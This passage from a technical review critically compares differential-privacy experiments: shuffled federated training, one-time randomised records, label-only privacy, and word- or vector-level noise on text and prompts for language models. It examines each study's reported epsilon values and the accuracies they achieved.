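*Camel* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2024) compares this method with its own on MNIST. With a total central ε of 10, this method reached 78.69% accuracy and Camel reached 84.83%. Both start from the randomiser in the Google study, and Xu and colleagues attribute Camel's higher accuracy to their privacy accounting. They track privacy loss over all rounds with Rényi differential privacy, a variant that composes more precisely, so the same ε allows more rounds of training. The older method also compresses its reports, which adds some error. Camel replaces the single shuffler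 with three servers that jointly shuffle encrypted fragments of the reports and can detect tampering, as long as two of the three are honest.

Xu and colleagues report ε for the whole training run, so their figures are easier to use than most. With 100 simulated clients, a local ε of 1.9 per report and 12,800 reports per round, the digit classifier improved as follows.

| Rounds | Accuracy on MNIST | Total central ε |
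|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83.66% | 9.25 |
| 1,000 | 88.74% | 15.05 |
| 2,000 | 91.25% | 24.97 |

On Fashion-MNIST, 2,000 training rounds gave about 76% accuracy at every batch size, with a central ε of at least 20. When Xu and colleagues ran ordinary DP-SGD on a trusted server, it reached the same accuracies at a smaller ε.

Training ran for 2,000 rounds with 12,800 reports a round. That makes 25.6 million reports from 60,000 images, so the model used each image about 427 times. If the servers colluded, the local privacy losses for one image would add up to an estimated ε of at least 800.

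Liu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *FLAME*, tried to reduce the noise by reporting fewer parameters. They trained a logistic regression with 7,850 parameters on MNIST, with 1,000 users and a local ε of 78.5 for each user's whole report. Splitting that ε across every parameter leaves 0.01 for each, which makes each value almost pure noise. Reporting 157 randomly chosen parameters at ε = 0.5 each raised accuracy by about 4 points, and reporting the 157 with the largest values instead added another 55.5 points.

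The shuffler can see which parameters a device reports, and that choice can itself reveal something about the user. Each device therefore hides its 157 real choices among about 2,400 decoys filled with random values. If the shuffler then guesses that a reported parameter is among the user's largest, it has a 6.25% chance of being right, compared with 2% for a blind guess.

Liu and colleagues calculated a central ε of 0.24 per epoch for this method and found it 33.94 points more accurate than centrally noised training at the same ε. A method without a trusted party should not normally beat one with a trusted party, and the result depends on how they calculated ε. Counting only the effect of shuffling gives ε = 20.53, and centrally noised training at that ε was more accurate than their method. The further reduction to 0.24 comes from the sampling formula, which assumes that what each person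 reports is chosen at random. In this method it depends on the person's data. If a parameter is among Alice's largest, her device reports it every time, not one time in fifty. The larger ε therefore looks like the safer figure to use in the comparison.

### Local, summed and shuffled noise on the same photographs

Under secure aggregation, each client must add enough noise for the worst case. *Lightweight Federated Learning with Differential Privacy and Straggler Resilience* (Hong, Lin and Duan, 2024) gives an example with 50 clients, of whom up to 10 may drop out of a round and up to 10 may collude with the server. A designer can then rely on noise from only 30 clients, so each client adds a thirtieth of the required variance. When all 50 report, the total noise variance is two thirds higher than required.

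In their alternative, every pair of clients agrees on a shared random vector, which one adds to its report and the other subtracts. These vectors cancel in the sum, but each client also adds a little noise of its own that doesn't cancel. The server therefore receives very noisy individual reports, but their sum has fairly little noise. If a client drops out, the vectors it shared with its partners no longer cancel, which makes that round noisier, but training continues.

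Hong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network, over 150 rounds. The privacy guarantee applies to a single image. Accuracy was 50.8% at ε = 3, 54.5% at ε = 6 and 61.9% at ε = 9. They report a gain of more than 15% over purely local noise and a smaller gain over securely summed noise.

Inconsistent results in the paper's own tables are a reason to be cautious about the smaller gain. The 61.9% accuracy is for a design that allows for up to 10 colluding clients, and accuracy falls only to 60.6% when the design allows for 20. But another table reports 53.4% for 15 colluding clients, at the same ε of 9 and with the same allowance for dropouts, when the result should lie between those two figures. A discrepancy of at least 7 points makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

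It's also unclear whether Hong and colleagues' ε covers one round or all of them. They define the privacy loss over all rounds, but their formula for the noise has no explicit term for the number of rounds. If ε = 3 applies to one round, simple addition over 150 rounds gives a total of 450. An exact calculation for Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives a lower total, but it is still nearly 60.

In *IntraShuffler*, Riya, Kotevska and Sun (2026) compared purely local noise with shuffled noise on the same photographs. They simulated 200 clients, with 20 taking part in each of 50 rounds, and let clients choose their own ε between 0.5 and 8 per round. The server gave less weight to noisier updates. Across three common ways of combining the updates, shuffling raised accuracy by about 3 points.

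| Where the noise enters | Network | Clients | ε | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted collector (Abadi and colleagues, 2016) | Pretrained on CIFAR-100 | None | 8 in total | 73% |
| Devices, then a shuffler (Erlingsson and colleagues) | Last layer only, pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 50,000, with one image each | 18 in total | Up to 66.6% |
| Devices, with noise that mostly cancels (Hong and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 50 | 3 to 9, apparently per round | 50.8% to 61.9% |
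| Devices only (Riya and colleagues) | MobileNet | 200 | 0.5 to 8 per round | 71.8% to 73.5% |
| Devices, then a shuffler (Riya and colleagues) | MobileNet | 200 | 0.5 to 8 per round | 74.6% to 76.2% |
| Devices only (Riya and colleagues) | DenseNet | 200 | 0.5 to 8 per round | 78.4% to 80.1% |
| Devices, then a shuffler (Riya and colleagues) | DenseNet | 200 | 0.5 to 8 per round | 81.6% to 83.3% |

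The ε values in the table measure different things. Riya and colleagues' values, for example, apply to one round, with no total given. This is the main reason purely local noise appears better than a trusted collector, which is impossible at equal privacy.

The protected unit probably matters even more. If ε = 8 protected everything a client holds, then for a network with a million parameters, the noise on one client's update would be about 600 times as long as the clipped update. Averaging 20 clients would still leave it about 135 times as long, and no network would learn much from that in 50 rounds. If ε instead protects a single image, as in the DP-SGD method that the study builds on, the noise can be much smaller. Each client has about 250 images, so one image has only a 250th of the influence on the client's average, and the noise can shrink to about half the length of the update. This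 reading makes the accuracies much easier to explain, but it means the guarantee covers only individual images, not all of a client's data.

The 3-point gain from shuffling is harder to explain. Shuffling improves accuracy only by letting devices add less noise, and Riya and colleagues attribute the gap to heavier noise in the unshuffled runs. But each round has only 20 updates, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ the closed formula from the section on shuffling gives no privacy amplification for fewer than about 200 reports, whatever the local ε. A more exact calculation might find a little amplification, but probably not enough to justify much less noise. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that less noise improves accuracy than that shuffling 20 updates makes it safe to add less noise.

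None of these studies tests all three kinds of noise under one total ε. Xu and colleagues do compare the communication and server time of shuffling and secure aggregation. For the digit classifier, their method sent a quarter of a kilobyte per client per round, compared with 55 kilobytes for secure aggregation, but its servers took 0.8 seconds per round instead of 0.2.

### From 60,000 images to millions of people

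The total local ε would be lower in a large deployment than in experiments on small image collections. The MNIST experiment that reached 91.25% accuracy used 25.6 million reports. If each report came from a different person, the total local ε per person would be 1.9 instead of 800 or more, and the fresh data would probably improve accuracy too. Simulations with 60,000 images cannot test this, because they have to reuse the data hundreds of times.

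These experiments used small models, and accuracy would be lower with a large one. At ε = 1.9, the Google study's randomiser needs about one report per parameter in each round to keep the noise at 1.7 times the longest possible gradient. That is 10,000 reports for a digit classifier and a billion for a model with a billion parameters. Retraining only the last layer avoids this problem but requires a good network already trained on other data.

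Conditions are also more favorable in simulation than on phones. In most of these experiments, every chosen client responds and the choice is truly random, as the sampling formula requires. Only Hong and colleagues design for dropouts. With up to 15 colluding clients and ε = 3, allowing for 30 dropouts among the 50 clients reduced accuracy from 51.7% to 47.2%.

The difference between protecting an image and protecting a person also grows with realistic data. Each client in Xu and colleagues' experiments holds 600 images, so a central guarantee of ε = 10 for one image weakens to ε = 6,000 for the client's whole collection. To protect the whole collection, the device would have to combine its images into one update, clip that update and randomise it once. The noise would then no longer shrink as the number of images on the device grows.

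## Training experiments on records collected once

A collector can ask each person for data once, rather than at every training step. Each device randomises its record before sending it, and the collector trains on the noisy records. Later processing cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, so the collector can make hundreds of passes over these records and fit any number of models. The total ε is that of the single report, as long as the collector doesn't ask the same people again.

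Collecting records once suits ordinary users better, because a person can answer one prompt and leave, whereas gradient training may need the same phones for many rounds. However, each device has to hide its whole record, including parts the model will turn out not to need, and the collector cannot adapt its questions to earlier answers.

### Counting people in 87,680 cells

The simplest thing to learn from such records is how many people hold each possible value. Erlingsson and colleagues tested this in the same 2020 study as their gradient experiments, using pictures so that errors would be easy to see. They took a mostly black drawing of a horse, 274 by 320 pixels, and treated each unit of a pixel's brightness as one person at that position. This gave 1,914,589 people in 87,680 cells, with an average of 22 per cell and a maximum of 255.

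Each device writes its cell as a list of 87,680 bits with a single 1. It flips each bit with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) and sends the position of each resulting 1 as a separate message. The collector counts the messages for each cell and corrects for the false messages.

| Who adds the noise | Local ε | Central ε | Messages per person | Root-mean-square error per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted collector | None | 1 | None | 2.78 |
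| Devices, then a shuffler | 8.55 | 1 | 18 | 12.96 |
| Devices, then a shuffler | 2.94 | 0.05 | 4,403 | 118.40 |
| Devices, then a shuffler | 2 | 0.011 | 10,452 | 129.13 |

The horse is clearly recognisable at a local ε of 8.55 but unrecognisable at a local ε of 2. At ε = 2 the collector would have had a smaller error by ignoring the reports and using an entirely black picture, whose error would have been at most 75. Shuffling does not change the counts, so the last row also shows the accuracy of purely local privacy at ε = 2.

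A local ε of 8.55 is weak protection if the shuffler colludes with the collector. Someone who gathers all 18 of Alice's messages can be almost certain that her true cell is among them, which narrows 87,680 possibilities to 18. Erlingsson and colleagues define local ε by comparing Alice's report with one from a person who holds no cell. The encodings of two cells differ in two bits, so the bound for distinguishing two possible positions is twice as large, at 17.1.

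In the same experiments, error was lower when devices reported only once. Splitting the local ε of 8.55 evenly over two rounds of reports raised the error from 12.96 to 88.49, and splitting it over five rounds raised it to 141.44. Halving ε raises the share of flipped bits from 0.02% to 1.4%, which produces about 70 times as many false messages, and a second round of reports cannot make up for that.

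### Why separate fragments hide people better

The central ε of 1 depends on sending each 1 as its own anonymous message. Each cell then receives about 370 false messages, give or take about 19. Alice adds one message to one cell, so she is as well hidden as in a single yes/no count.

If each device sent its 18 positions together, the combination would work like a fingerprint, because practically nobody else would report the same one. Erlingsson and colleagues calculated a central ε of 8.55 for reports sent whole, which means no gain from shuffling. This figure is the best bound they could prove, not a measured leak. The later formula from the section on shuffling gives no amplification either, because for this many people it gives none above a local ε of about 9.5, and the local ε for two whole reports is 17.1.

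As in other protocols that send several messages per person, the shuffler must hide which messages came from the same person. This is easier with 18 messages than with 10,000, so a high local ε makes the method more practical as well as more accurate.

Erlingsson and colleagues also propose a way to limit the damage from a single intercepted report. Each phone randomises its list once at a local ε of 8.55, stores the result, and sends several noisier copies of it. However many copies an attacker collects, the total privacy loss cannot exceed 8.55. With four copies, one intercepted copy has an ε of 6.94 and the error is 17.92. With 256 copies, one copy has an ε of 3.00 and the error is 18.39, but each phone would have to send about a million messages.

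Histograms also work on data closer to real usage statistics. From about 204 million browser reports with nearly 1.8 million possible values, the team recovered the 10,000 most frequent values at a central ε of 1 or less. A compressed encoding with the settings of Apple's deployed system recovered only about the top 100.

### A classifier built from counts

Histograms need a fixed list of cells, and almost every sentence or photograph would fall into a cell of its own. *Learning from End User Data with Shuffled Differential Privacy over Kernel Densities* (Wagner, 2025) uses a smooth density instead. The goal in its example is to find out what a healthcare app's users are writing about without the server reading any of their messages.

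Each person holds one example, consisting of a vector x and a class label. A public pretrained model produces the vector from a text or photograph, and similar items get nearby vectors. For a class with n examples, the density at a point y is

(1/n) · Σ exp(−‖x − y‖²),

where the sum runs over the examples in the class. The density is high if many examples lie close to y. The classifier gives a new item the label of the class with the highest density there. This resembles the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the few most similar training examples. Relying on a few examples would expose the people behind them, whereas a density averages over the whole class.

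Wagner's protocol turns the density into a series of yes/no counts.

1. The collector publishes a random vector ω, with coordinates drawn from a bell curve, and a random angle β.
2. Each device computes cos(√2·ω·x + β), a number between −1 and 1.
3. The device rounds this number to a bit, which is 1 with probability (1 + the cosine)/2.
4. The devices add up their bits with a shuffled counting protocol. From the count B, the collector estimates the sum of the cosines as F = 2B − n.
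5. After many rounds of this with fresh ω and β, which can all run at once, the collector estimates the density at any y as the average of 2·F·cos(√2·ω·y + β)/n.

The last step follows from a cosine identity. Twice the product of the two cosines, averaged over the random angle, equals cos(√2·ω·(x − y)). The average of this over ω equals exp(−‖x − y‖²). The random vectors don't depend on anyone's data, so publishing them causes no privacy loss.

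Each person answers one of these questions per coordinate of the vector, which makes 768 for the texts and 6,144 for the photographs. The composition rule therefore applies within the single report. With a total ε of 4.5 and 768 questions, each question gets an ε of about 0.027. In a class of 40,000 people, randomised response without a shuffler would give each count an error of about 7,500. A shuffled protocol as accurate as a trusted collector would have an error of about 50, less than the error of up to 100 from rounding the cosines.

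The devices can't choose their noise until the number of people in each class is known. Each person therefore first reports their label through ordinary randomised response, without a shuffler and with a separate ε for the label. Each person is then counted in the class they reported, even if it is the wrong one.

### Who sees the messages and who sees the model

This first step creates two guarantees. The total is ε against someone who sees only the finished classifier. The guarantee is weaker against the collector, or anyone else who sees everything it receives, because they also see the noisy labels. The total is then ε plus the label ε. With ε = 4.5 and a label ε of 5, the totals are 4.5 and 9.5.

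Both guarantees assume an honest shuffler. In Wagner's most accurate counting protocol, as in the multi-message sums described earlier, each device adds only a tiny share of the noise. If the shuffler colluded with the collector, they could read nearly all of Alice's 768 bits and use them to check any guess about her text.

### How accurate the classifier was

Wagner tested the classifier on Wikipedia summaries (DBPedia-14, with 560,000 training texts in 14 classes), news articles (AG News, 120,000 in 4 classes), sentences from film reviews (SST2, 67,300 in 2 classes) and the CIFAR-10 photographs. A second version of the classifier replaces the Gaussian density with the inner product, so it picks the class whose average vector is most similar to the new item. The table shows accuracy with a label ε of 5 and an ε of 4.5 (4.7 for the photographs). "Simple" is randomised response with one message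 per question, and "precise" is the protocol whose noise adds up across devices.

| Data | Gaussian, simple | Gaussian, precise | Class average, simple | Class average, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summaries | 76.1% | 76.9% | 46.2% | 93.1% |
| News articles | 66.8% | 68.5% | 42.2% | 85.6% |
| Film reviews | 70.3% | 72.2% | Not given | Not given |
| Photographs | 44.3% | 72.8% | 10.7% | 37.8% |

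The two gaps are there because Wagner's figures for the class average on film reviews repeat those for Wikipedia, apparently by mistake.

Without privacy, the class average beat the Gaussian density on every dataset. With a trusted collector, both came close to their accuracy without privacy even at small ε. Under shuffling, the better method depended on how much noise remained. On the photographs, the class average with simple counting did no better than guessing, while the Gaussian density with precise counting reached about 73%. The class average probably suffers more because the numbers it rounds can be as large as the square root of the vector's length, which is 78 for the photographs, while a cosine never exceeds 1. Accuracy was considerably lower with purely local noise than with shuffled noise.

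The 72.8% on photographs is higher than the 59.8% that the Google study reached with gradients at a central ε of 5. The comparison isn't fair, because Wagner's vectors come from a much larger network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Still, the result suggests that a single report per person can be enough with a good public model.

The method also tolerates wrong labels well. At a label ε of 3, 61% of the people in the Wikipedia experiment reported their true class, yet accuracy with the class average was 92.5%, against 93.1% with correct labels. The false labels were spread evenly over the other 13 classes, so they affected every class in much the same way. At a label ε of 1, 17% of the reported labels were true, and accuracy was 72.2%.

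With simple counting, each person sends 768 messages of 11 bits, or about a kilobyte. For a photograph, the total is around 11 kilobytes. The precise protocol needs a few times more communication in practice. A third protocol achieves δ = 0 but sends orders of magnitude more messages.

The collector can also use the densities to find out what a class is about by listing the dictionary words with the highest density. At ε of about 3.2, the class average with precise counting gave "movie, filmography, screenplay" for the film class. With simple counting, which left too much noise, it gave "kaptai, kakhi, kaloi".

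A collector can estimate density without a shuffler. *Approximate Kernel Density Estimation Under Metric-Based Local Differential Privacy* studies this for records that devices randomise under metric privacy, which still lets the collector tell distant points apart.

### When only the label is private

Hiding a label reduces accuracy much less than hiding a vector, because a label has only a few possible values. Label-only privacy uses this by applying the usual bound to datasets that differ in the label of one example and treating everything else about the example as public. Kamalika Chaudhuri and Daniel Hsu studied the idea in 2011. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) gives examples where it fits. An advertising company already knows which ads it showed someone, but not whether that person bought anything. A streaming service knows what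 people watched, but their ratings are private.

With K classes, randomised response keeps the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise replaces it with one of the other labels at random. The collector trains an ordinary network on the noisy labels. Because each device randomises its label only once, reusing the noisy labels in every pass doesn't increase ε. Ghazi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10.

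| ε | Labels that stay correct | Accuracy | Accuracy with two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 2 | 45% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 69% | 89.9% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 86% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| No privacy | 100% | 95.0% | Not applicable |

At ε = 2 most labels are wrong. Among photographs of cats, for example, 45% are labelled "cat", while each wrong label appears on only 6%. With thousands of cat photographs, the network can still learn the correct label.

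Two-stage training makes the reported labels more accurate by ruling out unlikely ones. The collector first trains a model on part of the data and uses it to guess the labels of the rest. Suppose the model gives a photograph a 50% chance of being a cat, a 30% chance of being a dog and a 2.5% chance of being each of the other eight classes. With ε = 1, randomised response over all ten classes returns the true label 23% of the time. Randomised response over only cat and dog, picking one at random when the true label is neither, returns it about 58% of the time. Each label is still used for only one report, so the guarantee stays the same. Ghazi and colleagues prove that this method, with the best number of candidates, returns the true label more often than any other method with the same ε and the same guesses.

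More classes make the problem harder. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one-stage training reached 21% accuracy at ε = 3, 46% at ε = 4 and 74% at ε = 8, compared with 76% without privacy.

In 2021 the best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 with whole records protected and no pretraining was 69.3% at ε = 3. Full-record training has improved since. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) first trains on computer-generated images and reports a gain of more than 15% over an earlier method at ε = 1. But *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) still describes label-only training as substantially more accurate than DP-SGD. The ε values for the two approaches are not quite comparable, for the same reason as in the Google study.

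The advantage has been proved for convex problems. When ε is below 1, label noise adds an error of order K/(ε√n) for n people, regardless of the number of parameters d. If devices instead add noise to whole gradients, the error is of order √d/(ε√n). A trusted collector who protects whole records adds an error of about √d/(εn), which can be smaller than the error from label noise when d is small and n is large.

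Researchers have also extended the method to labels that are numbers, as in *RPWithPrior* (2026).

### What label privacy leaves exposed

The collector sees every input unprotected and knows whose it is. Ghazi and colleagues stress that hiding only the labels may not be enough protection in all settings. For example, hiding a hospital patient's diagnosis while exposing the scan would protect very little.

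An accurate model can also reveal Alice's label without using her report. In the ε = 2 experiment, her noisy label is right 45% of the time, but the finished model is right about 82% of the time on photographs outside its training data. Anyone who has her photograph can run the model on it to predict her label. As with Terry Gross's height, this doesn't violate the guarantee.

CIFAR-10 is a favourable test because the photograph nearly determines its label. Advertising data is harder. In the public Criteo dataset, only 3% of ads led to a click. With ε = 2, randomised response would turn about 12% of non-clicks into false clicks, so more than four in five reported clicks would be false.

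*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested how much trained models reveal about their training labels. The researchers gave an attacker each example with either its real label or a plausible substitute from another model, and converted the attacker's success at telling them apart into a lower bound on ε. On CIFAR-10, the lower bounds for four label-private methods were about 1.9 to 2.2 at a stated ε of 10, and 0.4 to 0.9 at a stated ε of 1.

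The low values at ε = 10 are not evidence of strong protection, because models trained with no label noise scored only 2.1 to 2.5. The attack therefore detects only part of what can leak, and the noise at ε = 10 barely changed its results. With ten classes, randomised response at ε = 10 would change about 20 labels in 50,000.

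## Experiments with distance-based noise on text

A device can also add noise to the words of a text, so that the collector receives text it can store, search and train on as usual. As with the records in the previous section, the device randomises its data once, and the collector can reuse the result without further privacy loss. Most researchers who do this use metric privacy, which needs less noise because it lets readers tell unrelated words apart.

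### One sentence, word by word

The standard procedure adds noise to each word's vector and replaces the word with the vocabulary word nearest to the noisy vector. Asghar and colleagues randomised a note about Maria Gonzalez at ε = 10, and the sentence "She currently lives at 789 Oak Drive, San Francisco" became "she represent lives '789 poplar drive, st. antonio". "Oak" became "poplar" and "currently" became "represent", but "lives", "drive" and the house number did not change. In the same note, "diagnosed with depression" became "diagnosed with evanston", which is a city in Illinois. When they asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar, it wrote that the patient "was diagnosed in Evanston". The correction does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but it makes an obvious error look plausible.

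The output stops depending on the input as ε approaches 0, and every word eventually comes back unchanged as ε grows. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues, 2019) gives examples between these extremes. When the noise left words unchanged about 5% of the time, "hockey" was replaced with words such as "futsal", "broomball" and "stadiumarena". At about 30%, the replacements included "nhl" and "hockeydb".

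Synonyms are rare, as the section on distance-based proofs explained, even though these examples suggest a gradual change from unrelated words to synonyms. When ordinary Laplace noise is added to a number such as 400,000, a moderate ε usually returns a number within 100 of it. Text has almost no such middle range. *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024) measured how similar noisy texts were in meaning to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. For all four versions of the procedure it tested, similarity was at most 0.20 for any ε up to 1, and between 0.63 and 0.96 at ε = 50.

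### The experiments that later studies build on

Feyisetan and colleagues at Amazon tested the procedure on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, identifying which of ten people wrote an email, and matching questions about insurance to answers. They used a biLSTM, a type of network that reads a text in both directions and was common at the time. They either trained it on noisy text and tested it on the original, or the other way round. Accuracy rose with ε on all three tasks. It fell by less than 2% on film reviews, more on email authorship, and most on the insurance questions.

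One would expect this difference from the tasks. A film review contains many words that indicate the same verdict, so a classifier can do without some of them. The insurance questions averaged seven words, and replacing one word can change a question's meaning.

In the paper's set-up, a trusted curator collects the words and adds the noise before passing them to an analyst. The same program could run on a phone, and later studies mostly assume that it does. The paper formally protects only one word per user, although the film reviews in its experiments average over a hundred words.

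Feyisetan and colleagues chose ε by simulation, running the procedure 1,000 times on each word and counting how often the word came back unchanged and how many different replacements appeared. With 50-dimensional vectors and ε = 5, every word had at least 300 different replacements, and none came back unchanged more than 500 times. They argue that ε should be judged by such counts, because its meaning depends on the distance, and they state that they claim no guarantee in the classical sense.

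Feyisetan and colleagues also tested privacy with a program that guesses whether a model's training data included a given user's search queries. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a query from the training data above one that wasn't there, which is 0.5 for random guessing. With 300-dimensional vectors, the score was 0.98 at ε = 52, 0.61 at ε = 29 and 0.36 at ε = 23. They interpreted the scores at ε = 23 and below as better protection than chance. But at ε = 12 the score was 0.04, so a program that reversed its answers would have scored 0.96. The noisy queries may simply have looked different from ordinary ones, in which case the low scores are weak evidence of how well the noise hid anyone.

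### Choosing from a list, and protecting some words more

Later methods mostly change which replacements are possible or how much noise each word gets. SanText, from 2021, draws a replacement directly from a fixed vocabulary, favouring nearby words, without first adding noise to the word's vector. CusText, from 2023, gives each word its own list of possible replacements. A short list of similar words keeps the text readable, but two words with different lists have no privacy guarantee with a finite ε between them.

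*DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of word noise on prompts for a language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The model answered questions about documents of 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that a device had randomised at ε = 7. It was right 45% of the time with the standard procedure, 52% with SanText and 58% with the noise from InferDPT, a 2025 system. Each figure comes from 128 questions, so a gap of seven points could be partly chance.

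*STAMP* (Tian, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) varies the noise by word, depending on whether the word is sensitive (names and dates, for example) and whether it matters to the task. "Einstein" matters if the question is who developed the theory of relativity, but not if the question is when the Nobel Prize was established. Sensitive words that don't matter get the smallest ε, and ordinary words that do matter get the largest.

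STAMP also changes the noise by scaling each word's vector to length 1 and randomising only its direction. It then picks the vocabulary word whose direction is closest to the result. Tian and colleagues tested this on question answering with GPT-4 (the SQuAD dataset), predicting Yelp review ratings and classifying news topics. They added noise only when using the models, which others had trained on ordinary text.

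| ε per word, from most to least protected | Answer similarity, directional / Laplace | Yelp ratings, directional / Laplace | News topics, directional / Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 450 | 0.39 / 0.33 | 36% / 22% | 54% / 56% |
| 150 to 550 | 0.59 / 0.34 | 48% / 18% | 68% / 56% |
| 250 to 650 | 0.83 / 0.34 | 56% / 14% | 80% / 52% |
| No noise | 0.84 | 58% | 92% |

The gap between the two kinds of noise is hard to attribute to direction alone. If the vectors have length 1 and 768 dimensions, as in this experiment's directional method, a vector with standard Laplace noise at ε = 650 has an average cosine of about 0.65 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. With directional noise, the average is about 0.57. Laplace noise should therefore do about as well, and it should improve as ε rises, but it didn't. A difference in vector length or some other implementation detail probably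 explains more of the gap. The accuracies are also all multiples of 2%, which suggests test sets of about 50 texts.

The evidence for allocating ε unevenly is more consistent. At the same ε per word, varying the noise by group beat treating all words alike on all three tasks, especially when ε was small. Accuracy was highest when only one group of words received noise and fell as Tian and colleagues added noise to the other groups. The method gains accuracy by leaving more of the text unchanged, which is reasonable if it identifies the sensitive words correctly. However, its guarantee covers only pairs of texts whose words fall into the same groups in the same order, so it doesn't limit what a reader can learn about whether a given position held a name or an ordinary word.

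### Training on reviews with one budget for the whole text

A long text receives more total ε than a short one if every word gets the same amount. In *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes (2026) instead fixed the total ε for each review and compared ways of dividing it. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 90% of the noisy texts to tell positive from negative reviews, and tested it on the rest. They also trained an attacker on noisy texts to identify the author's gender from Trustpilot reviews, or which of ten people had written a Yelp review.

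The table gives F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and reach 100 for a perfect classifier. "Even" gives every word the same share of ε, and "by keyword" uses the program YAKE to give keywords less ε, and therefore more noise, than other words. Each score is an average over five ways of splitting the text into words and phrases.

| Reviews and total ε | Sentiment, even / by keyword | Attacker, even / by keyword | Identifiers left in the text, even / by keyword |
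|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 5.2 | 77.9 / 89.9 | 56.7 / 58.5 | 1.9% / 9.2% |
| Trustpilot, 52 | 84.4 / 94.6 | 57.8 / 62.2 | 6.7% / 15.3% |
| Trustpilot, 260 | 96.4 / 97.9 | 65.5 / 67.7 | 27.8% / 35.3% |
| Trustpilot, no noise | 98.2 | 72.1 | Not applicable |
| Yelp, 18.7 | 48.1 / 67.8 | 77.5 / 88.7 | 1.2% / 14.9% |
| Yelp, no noise | 87.8 | 94.4 | Not applicable |

Dividing ε by keyword produced the most accurate sentiment classifiers but also left more names and other identifiers in the text. Across all 180 combinations of methods, datasets and budgets, no method was best at both preserving accuracy and removing identifiers, and dividing ε evenly was rarely best at either.

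The scores at the smallest budgets are surprisingly high. An average Trustpilot review has 52 words, so a total budget of 5.2 leaves about 0.1 per word. In 300 dimensions, the noise would be more than a thousand units long, and the replacement words would be practically random. Yet the classifier scored 77.9. It probably relied on information that the noise left intact, since the procedure skips very common words, including "not" and "very", and keeps each review at roughly its original length.

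The same gap in the noise may explain the Yelp results. With an even split, sentiment scored exactly 48.1 in every run, which suggests that the classifier gave every review the same label. The attacker still scored 77.5 at identifying the author, and how people use common words such as "the" and "of" is a well-known clue to authorship.

### Noisy prompts and local repair

A person who sends a prompt to a language model wants a useful answer about their own text, so errors can't cancel over many people as they do in training. DP-MIND partly corrects these errors on the person's own device, which keeps a private list of which word replaced which. In the address example, if the remote model answered "antonio", the device would change it back to "Francisco". This correction doesn't weaken privacy because the list never leaves the device.

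DP-MIND also splits long documents into chunks and has the model carry notes from one chunk to the next. Liu and colleagues trained the model to take these notes from noisy text. On the documents of 56,000 tokens, this training raised accuracy from 45% to 73% with the standard noise and from 52% to 82% with SanText's. With the standard noise, the complete system's accuracy rose from 46% at ε = 6 to 73% at ε = 7 and 80% at ε = 8. The guarantee covers the document, but the remote model receives the question without noise, so the question can still reveal private information.

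### Sending vectors instead of words

The last step of the standard procedure replaces each noisy vector with the nearest word, which discards information a language model could use. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces PPFT, a method that skips this step and sends the vectors.

1. A small model on the device turns the prompt into one vector per token.
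2. The device averages each group of four neighbouring vectors into one.
3. It adds Laplace noise to each averaged vector, scales the result to length 1 and sends it.
4. The server passes the vectors to a language model trained to answer from them.

Training has two stages. The language model first learns to read clean vectors, using general questions. It then learns to work with noisy vectors, using medical and legal questions.

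Yoon and colleagues compared PPFT with three other methods on synthetic medical and legal questions, giving every method a total budget of 150. The first was the standard word noise. The second was whole-document rewriting, where a small language model on the device paraphrases the prompt and hides personal details. The third, PrivacyRestore, deletes sensitive phrases and sends one noisy vector that summarises them. The main results are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the last column is the average for a model with 1 billion.

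| Method | Medical (Pri-DDX) | Medical (Pri-NLICE) | Legal (Pri-SLJA) | Average | Average, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word noise | 23% | 35% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Rewriting | 46% | 29% | 37% | 38% | 26% |
| PrivacyRestore | 58% | 54% | 78% | 63% | 45% |
| PPFT | 59% | 70% | 90% | 73% | 57% |
| PPFT without noise | 93% | 90% | 95% | 93% | 76% |

Rewriting did better than word noise on two of the three tests with the larger model, but it often dropped the symptom that decided the diagnosis. On general common-sense questions, rewriting scored 6%, word noise 18% and PPFT 53%, compared with 61% for PPFT without noise. PPFT without its medical and legal training scored only 35% on the main tests, so some of its lead may come from that training.

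The budgets are also not comparable. For word noise, a budget of 150 covers the whole prompt, so each word in a 106-token prompt gets a local ε of about 1.4. For PPFT, 150 covers a single vector, at a metric ε of 75, and the same prompt produces 27 vectors. If they all change, the total is 4,050. Limiting PPFT to 150 for the whole prompt would make its noise 27 times as long, while allowing word noise 150 per word would make its noise 1/106 as long. The experiment therefore shows how accurate PPFT is at its own setting, but not that it would beat word noise under an equal guarantee.

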